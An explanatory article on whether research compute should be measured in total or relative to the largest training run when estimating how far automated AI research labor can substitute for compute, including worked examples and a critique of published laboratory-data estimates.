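# Total Experiment Compute or Compute Relative to the Largest Training Run: Which One Limits AI Research?

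## Background: labor, compute and the software intelligence explosion

AI research uses two main inputs, labor and compute. Labor is the work of thinking up ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Until recently people did nearly all of it, but AI systems now do a growing share. Compute is the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how far labor can make up for a shortage of compute, because automated labor could soon become abundant while new chips and data centers take years to build. If extra labor can substitute for compute, AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress enormously on existing hardware. Otherwise, they would soon run short of chips to test their ideas.

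Forecasters disagree about whether to measure the compute input as a laboratory's total experiment compute or as that total relative to the compute used in its largest training run. The reason for using the ratio is that a bigger flagship model may require bigger experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted both versions to the same data from four laboratories and found that labor and compute were substitutes when compute was measured as the total, but complements when it was measured as the ratio.

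### What a laboratory does with its compute

The released version of a language model comes from a final training run, a single computation that sets the model's numerical weights and can last three months or more. Much of the computing behind the model happens before that run. Researchers train small models to see whether a change to the design or the data helps. They also conduct scaling studies, training a series of increasingly large models to project how the same change would behave in a model too expensive to build just for the test. They rehearse the final run in derisking runs, and occasionally train an entire model that the company never releases. After a model is released, the company also needs compute for inference, which is running the model for users.

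Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, against $1.8 billion on serving users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final runs of released models, and that final runs also took a minority of the spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. These figures are in dollars, and a dollar probably buys less computation in experiments than in a final run, because chips sit idle between trials and after failed jobs. The remaining spending also covers work other than experiments, such as generating synthetic data.

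Research compute, written K_res, is the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments. The size of its largest training run, written K_tra, is the computing power it used to train its biggest current model.

Laboratories also increasingly use inference to run AI agents that write code and carry out research tasks. Economic models generally treat the output of those agents as labor, even though the agents run on the same chips used for training and experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat training, experimental and inference compute as three separate inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "compute" to mean the inference that runs automated researchers, and warns that his model does not cover shortages of experimental compute. Two papers that hold "compute" fixed can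 therefore be holding different quantities fixed.

### The research production function

Economists describe research with a production function, which links inputs to output. The output is improvement in algorithmic efficiency, A, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the compute needed to match an old model falls to a tenth, A has risen tenfold. They estimate that A rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text.

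How fast A improves depends on how much researchers have already discovered and on how much effort they are putting in now. Whitfill and Wu write this as

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K_res, L)^λ

where the symbols mean the following.

- Ȧ is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency rises over time, and θ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- φ (phi) captures the effect of past discoveries on present ones. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in A takes more effort than the last, which economists summarize as ideas getting harder to find. Above 1, each gain makes the next one easier.
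- F turns research compute K_res and labor L into a single quantity, effective research effort.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for people getting in each other's way or duplicating work. With λ at 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the pace.

The returns to research, r, is used throughout the literature and can be derived from this formula. It is the number of doublings of A that one doubling of research effort eventually yields. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ. When φ is below 1, past discoveries lower this rate as they accumulate. Growth stays steady only if effort grows just fast enough to offset this, which happens when A grows λ/(1−φ) times as fast as F. That ratio is r. (Several authors write β for 1−φ, so r is λ/β.) For example, if φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is 1.2.

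The derivation also suggests measuring r over a period of steady progress by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and effort to have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an r of about 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with 90 percent intervals that together run from about 0.4 to 3.2. These estimates are too uncertain for the first decimal place to be reliable.

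### Substitutes, complements and the ceiling

The formula so far leaves F open. The usual choice is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ · K_res^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much compute matters relative to labor. The parameter of interest is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by one percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants the same research effort at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent.

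When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and a laboratory could keep raising its research effort by adding labor alone. Similarly, the owner of a house with both a gas boiler and electric heaters can switch most of the heating to electricity if gas becomes expensive, and could do without gas altogether.

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is below 1, the two are complements. A taxi firm can carry more passengers by hiring a second driver for each car to cover the nights, but after that, hiring more drivers doesn't help unless the firm also gets more cars.

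When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the formula above would require dividing by zero, so we use its limit, the Cobb–Douglas function F = K_res^γ · L^(1−γ). A household that always spends a tenth of its income on restaurants has this elasticity, since it eats out half as often if restaurant prices double. In research, each doubling of labor with compute held fixed would multiply effort by the same factor, about 1.4 if γ is one half, however much labor there already is.

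Some authors write the same function with ρ (rho) in place of σ, where ρ = (σ−1)/σ, or equivalently σ = 1/(1−ρ). Positive ρ means substitutes, zero means Cobb–Douglas and negative ρ means complements. The ρ form is more compact: F = [γ · K_res^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ). If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so even infinite labor leaves effort no higher than γ^(1/ρ) · K_res, a ceiling that only more compute can raise.

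Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, uses this to derive maximum speeds for AI progress. It sets today's compute and labor each to 1, gives them equal weight, and calculates how much faster software could improve with unlimited labor and today's compute.

| ρ | σ | Maximum pace, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
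| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | about 30 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | about 1,000 |
| 0 | 1.00 | no ceiling |

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ when σ is near 1. Raising σ from 0.71 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from a sixfold speed-up to a thousandfold one, though the same difference might matter little in a study of factories. In Tadepalli's paper, σ describes substitution between different research tasks, so his values do not belong in this table.

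### The software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, while hardware stays fixed. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, the compute at one leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Better software can also be used in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware must first be manufactured.

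Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, and the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If instead the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then just over 1, and infinitely many would fit within eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, though nobody knows how soon.

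The dividing line is an r of 1, where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last. If each doubling takes three times as many, r is about 0.6, and if it takes 1.5 times as many, r is about 1.7.

The toy model leaves something out, however. Its researchers need hardware to exist, but they never need any to run an experiment.

### The compute objection

Skeptics start from that omission. They argue that machine learning is an empirical subject, and that past a certain point a laboratory with a fixed number of chips gains little from adding researchers, because they have to wait to use the chips. Getting more from each experiment helps for a while, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so the laboratory needs more experiments for each new gain, and progress slows.

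In the production function, Whitfill and Wu write the labor of an automated laboratory as L = H + A · K_inf/c, where H is human labor, A · K_inf/c is the number of AI researchers that inference compute K_inf can run, and c is the compute needed to run one of them at the starting level of efficiency. Raising A increases L but not K_res. If σ is below 1, effort therefore approaches a ceiling, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is 1 or more, an explosion remains possible, depending on the returns to research.

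The objection also casts doubt on the estimates of r, because they come from years in which compute was growing fast. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their best guess for r from between roughly 1 and 4 to between roughly 0.5 and 2, a range that extends to both sides of the dividing line.

Skeptics have applied to AI research a σ of 0.7, estimated for labor and capital in American manufacturing. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Davidson thinks the figure is a weak guide. Such estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by many powers of ten. Factories also have no equivalent of running a smaller experiment and extrapolating, as AI researchers can.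 He considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely, based on reasoning and conversations with researchers rather than measurement. In September 2026, OpenAI described compute as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

Davidson's further reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given capability takes half the compute it used to, the same chips can run twice as many trials of that kind, so the input that was assumed to be fixed grows. A skeptic can answer that trials at a fixed level of capability are beside the point, because researchers need to know whether an idea works in models close to the largest that the laboratory trains. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms increase effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion, so the number of experiments the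 laboratory can run at the size of its largest training run does not change.

So the objection depends on what "compute" means. Chan and colleagues conclude that if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, the limited data available would rule out a software intelligence explosion. They also conclude that it is unclear whether experiments need this. Cunningham and colleagues list the same uncertainty among the weaknesses of existing estimates.

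Suppose a laboratory's research compute grows from ten units to a hundred, while its largest training run grows from one unit to ten. Its researchers can now run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but still only ten at the size of the largest run. It is unclear whether the compute input to their research has grown tenfold or not at all. Growth on this scale is ordinary. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) lists total compute spending as rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, rates that give a tenfold increase in about two years. Research compute and the size of the largest run need not grow together, however. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's research and development compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

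## Writing down the two measures and seeing why they disagree

Under the total-compute measure, the compute input to research is simply K_res. A laboratory that doubles its research compute has doubled the input, however large its models have become. The frontier-relative measure counts the experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest training run. Whitfill and Wu write that number as

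E = x · K_res / K_tra

The fraction K_res/K_tra is the number of times the laboratory could repeat its largest run using its research compute. Researchers rarely need to repeat it in full, because they can often do a smaller run and extrapolate from the result. The factor x, which is at least 1, is how many times more experiments they can run this way. If they can tell whether an idea works from a run a thousandth the size of the largest one, x is 1,000, and a laboratory whose research compute equals its largest run can test a thousand ideas instead of one.

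In the formula, one useful experiment takes K_tra/x units of compute. With x fixed at 1,000, that is always 0.1 percent of the largest run, so experiments grow as the models do. But if researchers could keep learning all they need from experiments of the same absolute size while the largest run grew a thousandfold, x would grow a thousandfold too. The two increases would cancel, and E would depend on K_res alone, which is the total-compute measure. The two measures therefore disagree about whether x grows along with the largest run. If x stays fixed, the frontier-relative measure applies regardless of how big x is, even if it is a million.

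### Where the ratio came from

The idea first appears in Tom Davidson's April 2025 Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, as the skeptic's reply to his point about better algorithms, a reply he didn't accept. He calls experiments close in size to the largest training runs "near-frontier", and gives as an example one that uses 1 percent of the laboratory's compute. Taken literally, that figure would let every laboratory run exactly a hundred such experiments at a time, however many chips it bought.

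He gave a better definition in the discussion that followed. A reader had objected that if labor and compute were complements, AI companies should be spending less and less of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, which seemed plainly false. Replying beneath the Forethought note, Davidson agreed that this counted against the simple model. He thought a more realistic model might survive, in which a near-frontier experiment takes 1 percent of the compute used to train a frontier model. The number a laboratory can run is then

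E = 100 · C_t / C_f

where C_t is the laboratory's total compute and C_f is the compute that its frontier training run takes. If C_t refers to the compute available for experiments, this is the formula above with x set to 100. Davidson pointed out that companies would then have to spend much more on compute over time just to keep E constant, so heavy spending on compute would no longer be evidence against complements.

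Whitfill and Wu put the ratio in a form they could estimate. They treated x as a fixed number. In a forecast, that means assuming AI researchers will be no better than human researchers at extrapolating from small runs.

### The cheapest mix of researchers and compute

Economists cannot observe research effort directly, so they infer σ, the elasticity of substitution, from how laboratories change their mix of researchers and compute when relative prices change. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) applied this reasoning to scientists and compute. Its main model assumes a σ of 1, and a sensitivity test uses compute's share of research spending to check whether a higher or lower value fits the data better. The paper measures compute as the total, without adjusting for the size of the largest model.

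Whitfill and Wu start by splitting a laboratory's decisions into two stages. The laboratory first decides how large a model to train, how much compute to set aside for inference, and how much research effort it wants. It then buys that research effort as cheaply as it can. Only the second stage is needed to estimate σ. The laboratory chooses L and K_res to minimize

w · L + r · K_res

while holding F(K_res, L) at the level it has decided on. Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. (In this section r is always a price, and never the returns to research.) They also assume that all research labor was human before 2025.

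When the laboratory has found the cheapest mix, the last dollar it spends on compute adds exactly as much research effort as the last dollar it spends on researchers. Otherwise it could move a dollar from one to the other and get more effort for the same money. An extra unit of compute adds ∂F/∂K_res to research effort and costs r, while an extra researcher adds ∂F/∂L and costs w. Equal value per dollar therefore means

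w / r = (∂F/∂L) / (∂F/∂K_res)

Differentiating the CES function gives the right-hand side:

(∂F/∂L) / (∂F/∂K_res) = ((1−γ)/γ) · (K_res/L)^(1/σ)

So when each researcher already has plenty of compute, one more researcher is worth a lot compared with one more unit of compute. The lower σ is, the faster this relative value climbs as compute per researcher rises. Setting the expression equal to w/r and solving for compute per researcher gives

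K_res/L = (γ/(1−γ))^σ · (w/r)^σ

and taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

ln(K_res/L) = σ·ln(γ/(1−γ)) + σ·ln(w/r)

This is the estimating equation for the total-compute measure. The first term is constant as long as γ, the weight on compute, doesn't change. The slope of the line is σ. If wages double relative to the price of compute and laboratories respond by quadrupling compute per researcher, σ is 2.

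The frontier-relative measure requires only one change to this argument, which is that the laboratory is now buying experiments. A useful experiment takes K_tra/x units of compute, so it costs r·K_tra/x. Putting E in place of K_res, and this new price in place of r, gives

ln(E/L) = σ·ln(γ/(1−γ)) + σ·ln(w·x/(r·K_tra))

To compare this with the first equation, we need the same quantity on the left. Substituting x·K_res/K_tra for E and moving the extra terms to the right gives

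ln(K_res/L) = [σ·ln(γ/(1−γ)) − (1−σ)·ln x] + σ·ln(w/r) + (1−σ)·ln K_tra

The extrapolation factor x is part of the constant in square brackets, so its size doesn't affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays the same over time. The important difference from the first equation is the last term, (1−σ)·ln K_tra.

Two opposing effects produce the coefficient 1−σ. When the largest run grows by one percent, each useful experiment takes one percent more compute, so running the same number of experiments takes one percent more research compute. But each experiment also becomes one percent more expensive relative to researchers, so the laboratory runs σ percent fewer experiments per researcher. If σ is below 1, the first effect is larger, and research compute per researcher rises as models get bigger. If σ is above 1, the second effect is larger, and research compute per researcher falls as the laboratory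 relies more on people. If σ equals 1, the effects cancel and both measures lead to the same equation.

Both derivations take the size of the largest run as given. If frontier-sized experiments took too much compute, a laboratory could also train a smaller flagship model, but in this setup it makes that choice in the first stage.

### One laboratory, two elasticities

The following invented numbers describe one laboratory at two dates. Between those dates, chips became much cheaper, wages stayed flat and everything else grew.

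| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, L | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times more |
| Yearly cost of a researcher, w | $1 million | $1 million | none |
| Research compute, K_res | 10 units | 10,000 units | 1,000 times more |
| Price of a unit of compute, r | $10 million | $1 million | 10 times cheaper |
| Largest training run, K_tra | 1 unit | 1,000 units | 1,000 times larger |
| Spending on researchers | $100 million | $1 billion | 10 times more |
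| Spending on research compute | $100 million | $10 billion | 100 times more |
| Compute's share of research spending | 50% | 91% | |

Under the total-compute measure, we need only two of these changes. Wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, and compute per researcher rose a hundredfold, from 0.1 units to 10. The constant drops out when we subtract the earlier date from the later one, which leaves

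ln 100 = σ · ln 10

so σ is 2, and labor and compute are substitutes.

Under the frontier-relative measure, the thousandfold growth of the largest run enters as well:

ln 100 = σ · ln 10 + (1−σ) · ln 1,000

Dividing by ln 10 gives 2 = σ + 3(1−σ), so σ is 0.5. The same laboratory's payroll and chip spending now imply that labor and compute are complements.

*Multifactor CES General Equilibrium* (2016) estimated elasticities for whole industries using data from only two dates, by regressing the growth in each input's share of costs on the growth in its price. Each input provides one data point, so an industry with many inputs has enough points to fit a line. With only labor and compute, two dates yield a single estimate of the elasticity, with no data left to test the model.

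### The price that fell and the price that rose

Both calculations take every figure in the table as given, including the rise in compute's share of spending from 50 to 91 percent. They differ in which price they assume the laboratory was responding to. The price of a unit of compute fell to a tenth of its earlier level, but the cost of an experiment the size of the largest run rose a hundredfold, from $10 million to $1 billion, because it needed a thousand times as much compute.

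We can see why this matters by rewriting the estimating equation in terms of money:

(spending on compute) / (spending on labor) = constant · (price of the compute input / wage)^(1−σ)

If compute gets cheaper and its share of spending still rises, the laboratory must have bought enough extra compute to more than offset the lower price. This happens only with substitutes. If compute gets more expensive and its share rises, the laboratory must have found it hard to cut back, which is how complements behave. Similarly, a family that spends more on flights after fares fall has probably given up some other kind of holiday, while a family that spends more on heating after gas prices rise still has to keep the house warm.

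In the example, the ratio of compute spending to labor spending rose from 1 to 10. If the price fell tenfold, σ must be 2 to produce this change, and if the price rose a hundredfold, σ must be 0.5. Whitfill and Wu explain their opposite results in the same way. In their data, labor's share of spending declined while the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages and the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

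The difference between the two measures also explains the exchange in the comments on the Forethought note. One reader expected compute's share to shrink if compute and labor were complements. That was right for total compute, because an input's share falls as it gets cheaper when σ is below 1. The same reader argued that the two couldn't be close complements when compute had grown so much faster than labor. Another comment answered that the quantities alone can't show this, because the relative price had also changed by many powers of ten. Unless σ is zero, a laboratory will buy more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper, and σ measures how much more. Davidson's ratio goes further than this correction, because under his measure the price of compute rises instead of falling.

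The measures do agree about how valuable a little more of each input is today. Cunningham and colleagues show that at the cheapest mix of inputs, with constant returns to scale, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the laboratory gets one percent more of that input. Under either measure, if the size of the largest run is held fixed, one percent more research compute at the later date would therefore raise research effort by about 0.91 percent, and one percent more researchers would raise it by about 0.09 percent. Cunningham and colleagues note that even if a laboratory isn't minimizing its costs, the shares still reflect what it believes the inputs are worth.

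The two answers imply very different growth in research effort when labor grows by a large factor, as it would if AI systems took over research. Suppose the invented laboratory keeps its later stock of compute and its later largest run, and its labor increases a hundredfold. With a σ of 2, research effort more than triples. With a σ of 0.5, it rises by about 10 percent, and even unlimited labor would add practically nothing more. A forecaster who knew only the laboratory's spending shares could not tell which outcome to expect.

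### Between the two measures

Useful experiments might grow as models grow, but more slowly. To allow for this, we can write the compute input as

E = K_res / K_tra^δ

This generalization is this reference's own, not Davidson's or Whitfill and Wu's. The exponent δ (delta), the frontier exponent, is the percentage by which the compute needed for one useful experiment rises when the largest run grows by one percent. The formula gives the total-compute measure when δ is 0 and the frontier-relative measure, apart from the fixed factor x, when δ is 1. When δ is 0.5, making the largest run a hundred times bigger requires experiments ten times bigger. In the earlier formula, this is equivalent to letting x grow in proportion to K_tra^(1−δ).

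A useful experiment now costs an amount proportional to r·K_tra^δ. The same steps as before lead to

ln(K_res/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + δ(1−σ)·ln K_tra

For the invented laboratory, this becomes 2 = σ + 3δ(1−σ), which we can solve for σ:

σ = (2 − 3δ) / (1 − 3δ)

As δ goes from 0 to 1, σ behaves quite differently from the smooth decline one might expect, from 2 through 1 to 0.5.

| Frontier exponent δ | Price of a useful experiment, later compared with earlier | Implied σ |
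|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times cheaper | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times cheaper | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times cheaper | 11 |
| 1/3 | unchanged | none |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times more expensive | −1 (impossible) |
| 2/3 | 10 times more expensive | 0 (perfect complements) |
| 0.8 | 25 times more expensive | 0.29 |
| 1 | 100 times more expensive | 0.5 |

As δ rises from zero, σ at first goes up, because a smaller fall in price has to account for the same tenfold shift in spending. At a δ of one third, the price of a useful experiment hasn't changed relative to wages, so nothing in the model accounts for the change in how the laboratory divides its money.

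When δ is above one third, experiments have become more expensive, so the inputs would have to be complements. But even perfect complements raise the ratio of spending only as much as the price rises. If a laboratory needs a fixed number of experiments per researcher and the price triples, it spends three times as much on experiments per researcher. To explain a tenfold rise in the ratio, the price must therefore have risen at least tenfold, which happens only when δ reaches two thirds. From one third up to that point, no valid σ exists. At two thirds, σ is zero, which is the case of perfect complements, and beyond that it rises slowly toward 0.5.

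The lower edge of this gap is the growth of w/r divided by the growth of K_tra, and the upper edge is the growth of compute per researcher divided by the growth of K_tra, with all growth measured in logarithms. If compute per researcher grows exactly as fast as w/r, the gap disappears, compute's share of spending stays constant, and σ is 1 for every δ but one. At that one value, the price of an experiment hasn't moved, so any σ would fit. The disagreement between the measures therefore comes from a change in spending shares combined with uncertainty about which way the price moved.

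### What spending can tell us about σ

Data from two dates give one equation with two unknowns, σ and δ. To solve for σ, a forecaster needs a value for δ from another source, and choosing either of the two measures implicitly assumes one.

A forecaster who thinks the two measures are equally likely to be right would do better to run the forecast once with each consistent pair of values, and weight the results afterward, than to average the elasticities. In the example, the average is 1.25, which the formula gives only if δ is −1, meaning that useful experiments shrink as models grow. No value of δ gives a σ of 1.

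Suppose someone established by other means that δ was 0.5 at the invented laboratory. We should then conclude that some other assumption in the model had failed. Perhaps γ rose because researchers moved to methods that need more compute whatever its price. Perhaps the laboratory couldn't hire as many people as it wanted at the going wage, or the listed price of compute wasn't what it actually paid. An impossible σ at least makes it clear that an assumption is wrong, but equally faulty assumptions can also produce a plausible σ, such as 2 or 0.5.

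Data on more laboratories and more years could in principle determine both σ and δ. The coefficient on ln(w/r) is σ, and the coefficient on ln K_tra is δ(1−σ), so dividing the latter by 1−σ gives δ. Whitfill and Wu's frontier-relative regression does not force the coefficient on ln K_tra to equal 1−σ, so it also allows δ to lie between 0 and 1. They observe that if the total-compute measure were correct, adding ln K_tra shouldn't change the estimate of σ. But the two coefficients can be separated only if prices and the size of the largest training run move independently. If the largest run grew a thousandfold every time compute became ten times cheaper, as it does in the example, no amount of data from that laboratory would separate them.

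Economists have met this problem in other industries. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) warns that technologies which make one input more productive are probably correlated with how much of that input firms use, and that ignoring this biases the estimated elasticity. Growth in the largest run works like such a technology in reverse, since it reduces the number of useful experiments in each unit of compute. If we leave it out, comparing two dates gives

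measured σ = true σ + δ(1 − true σ) · (growth of K_tra / growth of w/r)

again with growth in logarithms. In the example the last fraction is 3. If the truth were a σ of 0.5 and a δ of 1, someone using the total-compute measure would get 0.5 + 0.5 · 3, or 2, and mistake complements for substitutes.

Better algorithms can cause a similar error in the total-compute measure if they let the same chips do more experimental work. They cancel out of the frontier-relative measure. Suppose algorithms became ten times more efficient between the two dates in the example. Compute measured in useful work would then have become a hundred times cheaper, and each researcher would have a thousand times as much. That gives a σ of 1.5, so labor and compute would still be substitutes, though weaker ones than the raw figures imply.

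The labor input may also need adjusting. A comment under the Forethought note suggests that effective labor could have grown faster than headcount because researchers now have better tools. If each researcher became b times as productive, the estimating equation would gain a term (1−σ)·ln b, with the same coefficient that K_tra has under the frontier-relative measure. With the total-compute measure, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the σ in the example from 2 to about 2.4. Because the coefficients match, a laboratory whose researchers became twice as productive would buy the same mix of labor and compute as one whose useful experiments became twice as large. We could not tell the two cases apart from the laboratory's accounts and would have to look at the experiments.

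## Estimating substitutability from laboratory data

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, at leading AI laboratories. They collected yearly figures for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek for 2023 and 2024. Each observation covers one laboratory in one year (a firm-year). The main regressions use 27 observations, but the listed periods add up to only 25, and Whitfill and Wu don't explain the difference.

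### Where the numbers come from

Laboratories publish few of the figures that the estimating equations need, so much of the dataset is guesswork.

| Variable | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount, L | PitchBook, a company database | Researchers are a constant share of all staff |
| Training compute, K_tra | Epoch AI's list of notable models | A year without a major release repeats the previous year's figure |
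| Research compute, K_res | One third of K_tra | A ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 holds for every laboratory and year |
| Wage, w | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Salary is always 40 percent of total pay |
| Price of compute, r | Cloud rental rates for the chips each laboratory was probably using | Renting a chip costs about as much as owning one |

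Some of these assumptions can be wrong without changing the estimate of σ. The regressions give each laboratory its own constant, known as a fixed effect, so they compare a laboratory only with itself in other years. If PitchBook's headcount is always twice the true number of researchers, the constant absorbs the error. Errors that grow or shrink over time are more serious. For example, a laboratory that starts selling products probably hires sales and support staff faster than researchers, so the data would understate the growth of its compute per researcher.

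The training figure also only approximates the size of the largest run, because it adds up the training compute of all the models on Epoch AI's list that a laboratory trained in a given year. Several mid-sized models can therefore count for as much as one big one.

### Two estimates and six ways of getting them

Whitfill and Wu fitted the two estimating equations from the previous section and obtained a σ of 2.58 with total compute and −0.10 with the frontier-relative measure.

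Each estimate has two standard errors. The clustered standard error allows for similarity between observations from the same laboratory, and is 0.34 for the total-compute estimate and 0.18 for the frontier-relative one. The Monte Carlo standard error also allows for uncertainty in the variables. It comes from rerunning the regressions many times with random noise added to each variable in proportion to its uncertainty, which raises the figures to 0.66 and 0.42.

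The range within two Monte Carlo standard errors of the estimate is about 1.3 to 3.9 for total compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for the frontier-relative measure. Neither range includes 1, so this kind of noise can't explain why one estimate implies substitutes and the other complements. A negative σ is impossible in the model, and Whitfill and Wu treat −0.10 as indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra frontier-sized experiments. But the top of the range matches the manufacturing figure of 0.7, which under Davidson's assumptions allows roughly a sixfold speed-up. Even for a forecaster who accepts the frontier-relative result, the ceiling could therefore be anywhere from no speed-up to a large one.

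The paper repeats both regressions with different data and methods. The table gives clustered standard errors in parentheses and, where the paper reports them, Monte Carlo standard errors after the slash.

| Data or method | Firm-years | σ, total-compute measure | σ, frontier-relative measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34 / 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18 / 0.42) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67 / 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46 / 0.57) |
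| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45 / 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13 / 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56 / 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28 / 0.42) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10 / 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12 / 0.16) |

The paper reports estimates without 2024, because AI systems may already have been doing some of the research by then, and estimates for DeepMind alone, because its wage data are the best. It describes the results as qualitatively similar in every case, with substitutes under total compute and complements under the frontier-relative measure. This overstates the evidence for substitutes under total compute. The estimate from 2020 onward is less than one standard error above 1, and with adjusted compute prices it falls below 1. The frontier-relative estimates are much steadier, for a reason that has little to do with research.

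### The ratio that never moves

To calculate the number of frontier-sized experiments, E = x · K_res/K_tra, Whitfill and Wu needed yearly data on research compute, which they didn't have. They relied on one press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost a third as much as its training compute, and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. E is therefore x/3 throughout the data, including for DeepMind in 2014 and DeepSeek in 2023. The regression is supposed to show how laboratories trade researchers against frontier-sized experiments, but the number of experiments never changes in the data.

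We can work out what the regression measures instead. It has the form

ln(K_res/L) = a + σ·ln(w/r) + b·ln K_tra

where a is a constant (one for each laboratory) and b is whatever coefficient fits best. Replacing K_res with K_tra/3 turns the left-hand side into ln K_tra − ln 3 − ln L. If we then solve for headcount, we get

ln L = −(a + ln 3) − σ·ln(w/r) + (1−b)·ln K_tra

This is a regression of headcount on relative prices and training compute. The reported σ is minus the coefficient on relative prices, so an estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, headcount was 0.10 percent higher when wages were one percent higher relative to the price of compute. The estimate uses no information about research compute. The number 3 appears only in the constant, so a ratio of one half or one fiftieth would have produced the same σ.

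A headcount that barely responds to prices could still be a sign of complements, if laboratories really did run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year. But it could equally mean that they hired according to how much money they had raised, or that the wage data are too rough to show a response. The similar values in the right-hand column don't help us choose between these explanations, because every row makes the same assumption about the ratio. The Monte Carlo errors reflect only independent noise in each variable, so they don't account for the possibility that the true ratio drifted as prices changed.

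Whitfill and Wu call research compute the coarsest of their variables and warn in a footnote that the frontier-relative estimate "could be badly wrong" because it effectively holds one of the inputs constant.

Leaving b free makes matters worse. The paper doesn't report its value, and imposing the theoretical value of 1−σ changes the headcount equation to

ln L = constant + σ·ln(r·K_tra/w)

The quantity in brackets is the price of a frontier-sized experiment relative to a researcher's wage. Whitfill and Wu say that this relative price rose over the period, and headcounts rose too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu's data for headcount growth by a factor of two to three a year at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. Because both rose, the restricted equation would tend to give a positive σ. For example, if headcount doubled each time the relative price quadrupled, σ would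 be 0.5. The impossible negative value therefore probably comes from letting b vary, and a regression that followed the theory could give a noticeably higher number.

It would still point to complements as long as headcount grew more slowly than the relative price of an experiment, which is the same as payroll growing more slowly than spending on training. Under the total-compute measure, that same slower payroll growth implies substitutes. The dataset sets research compute at a fixed fraction of training compute, so the 2.58 estimates how training compute per employee responded to prices. Both columns assume that research compute kept pace with training compute, and better figures for the ratio of the two could change either column.

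### Should an extra variable have changed the answer?

Whitfill and Wu give one argument for the frontier-relative version. If total compute is the right measure, adding training compute shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate dropped from 2.58 to −0.10.

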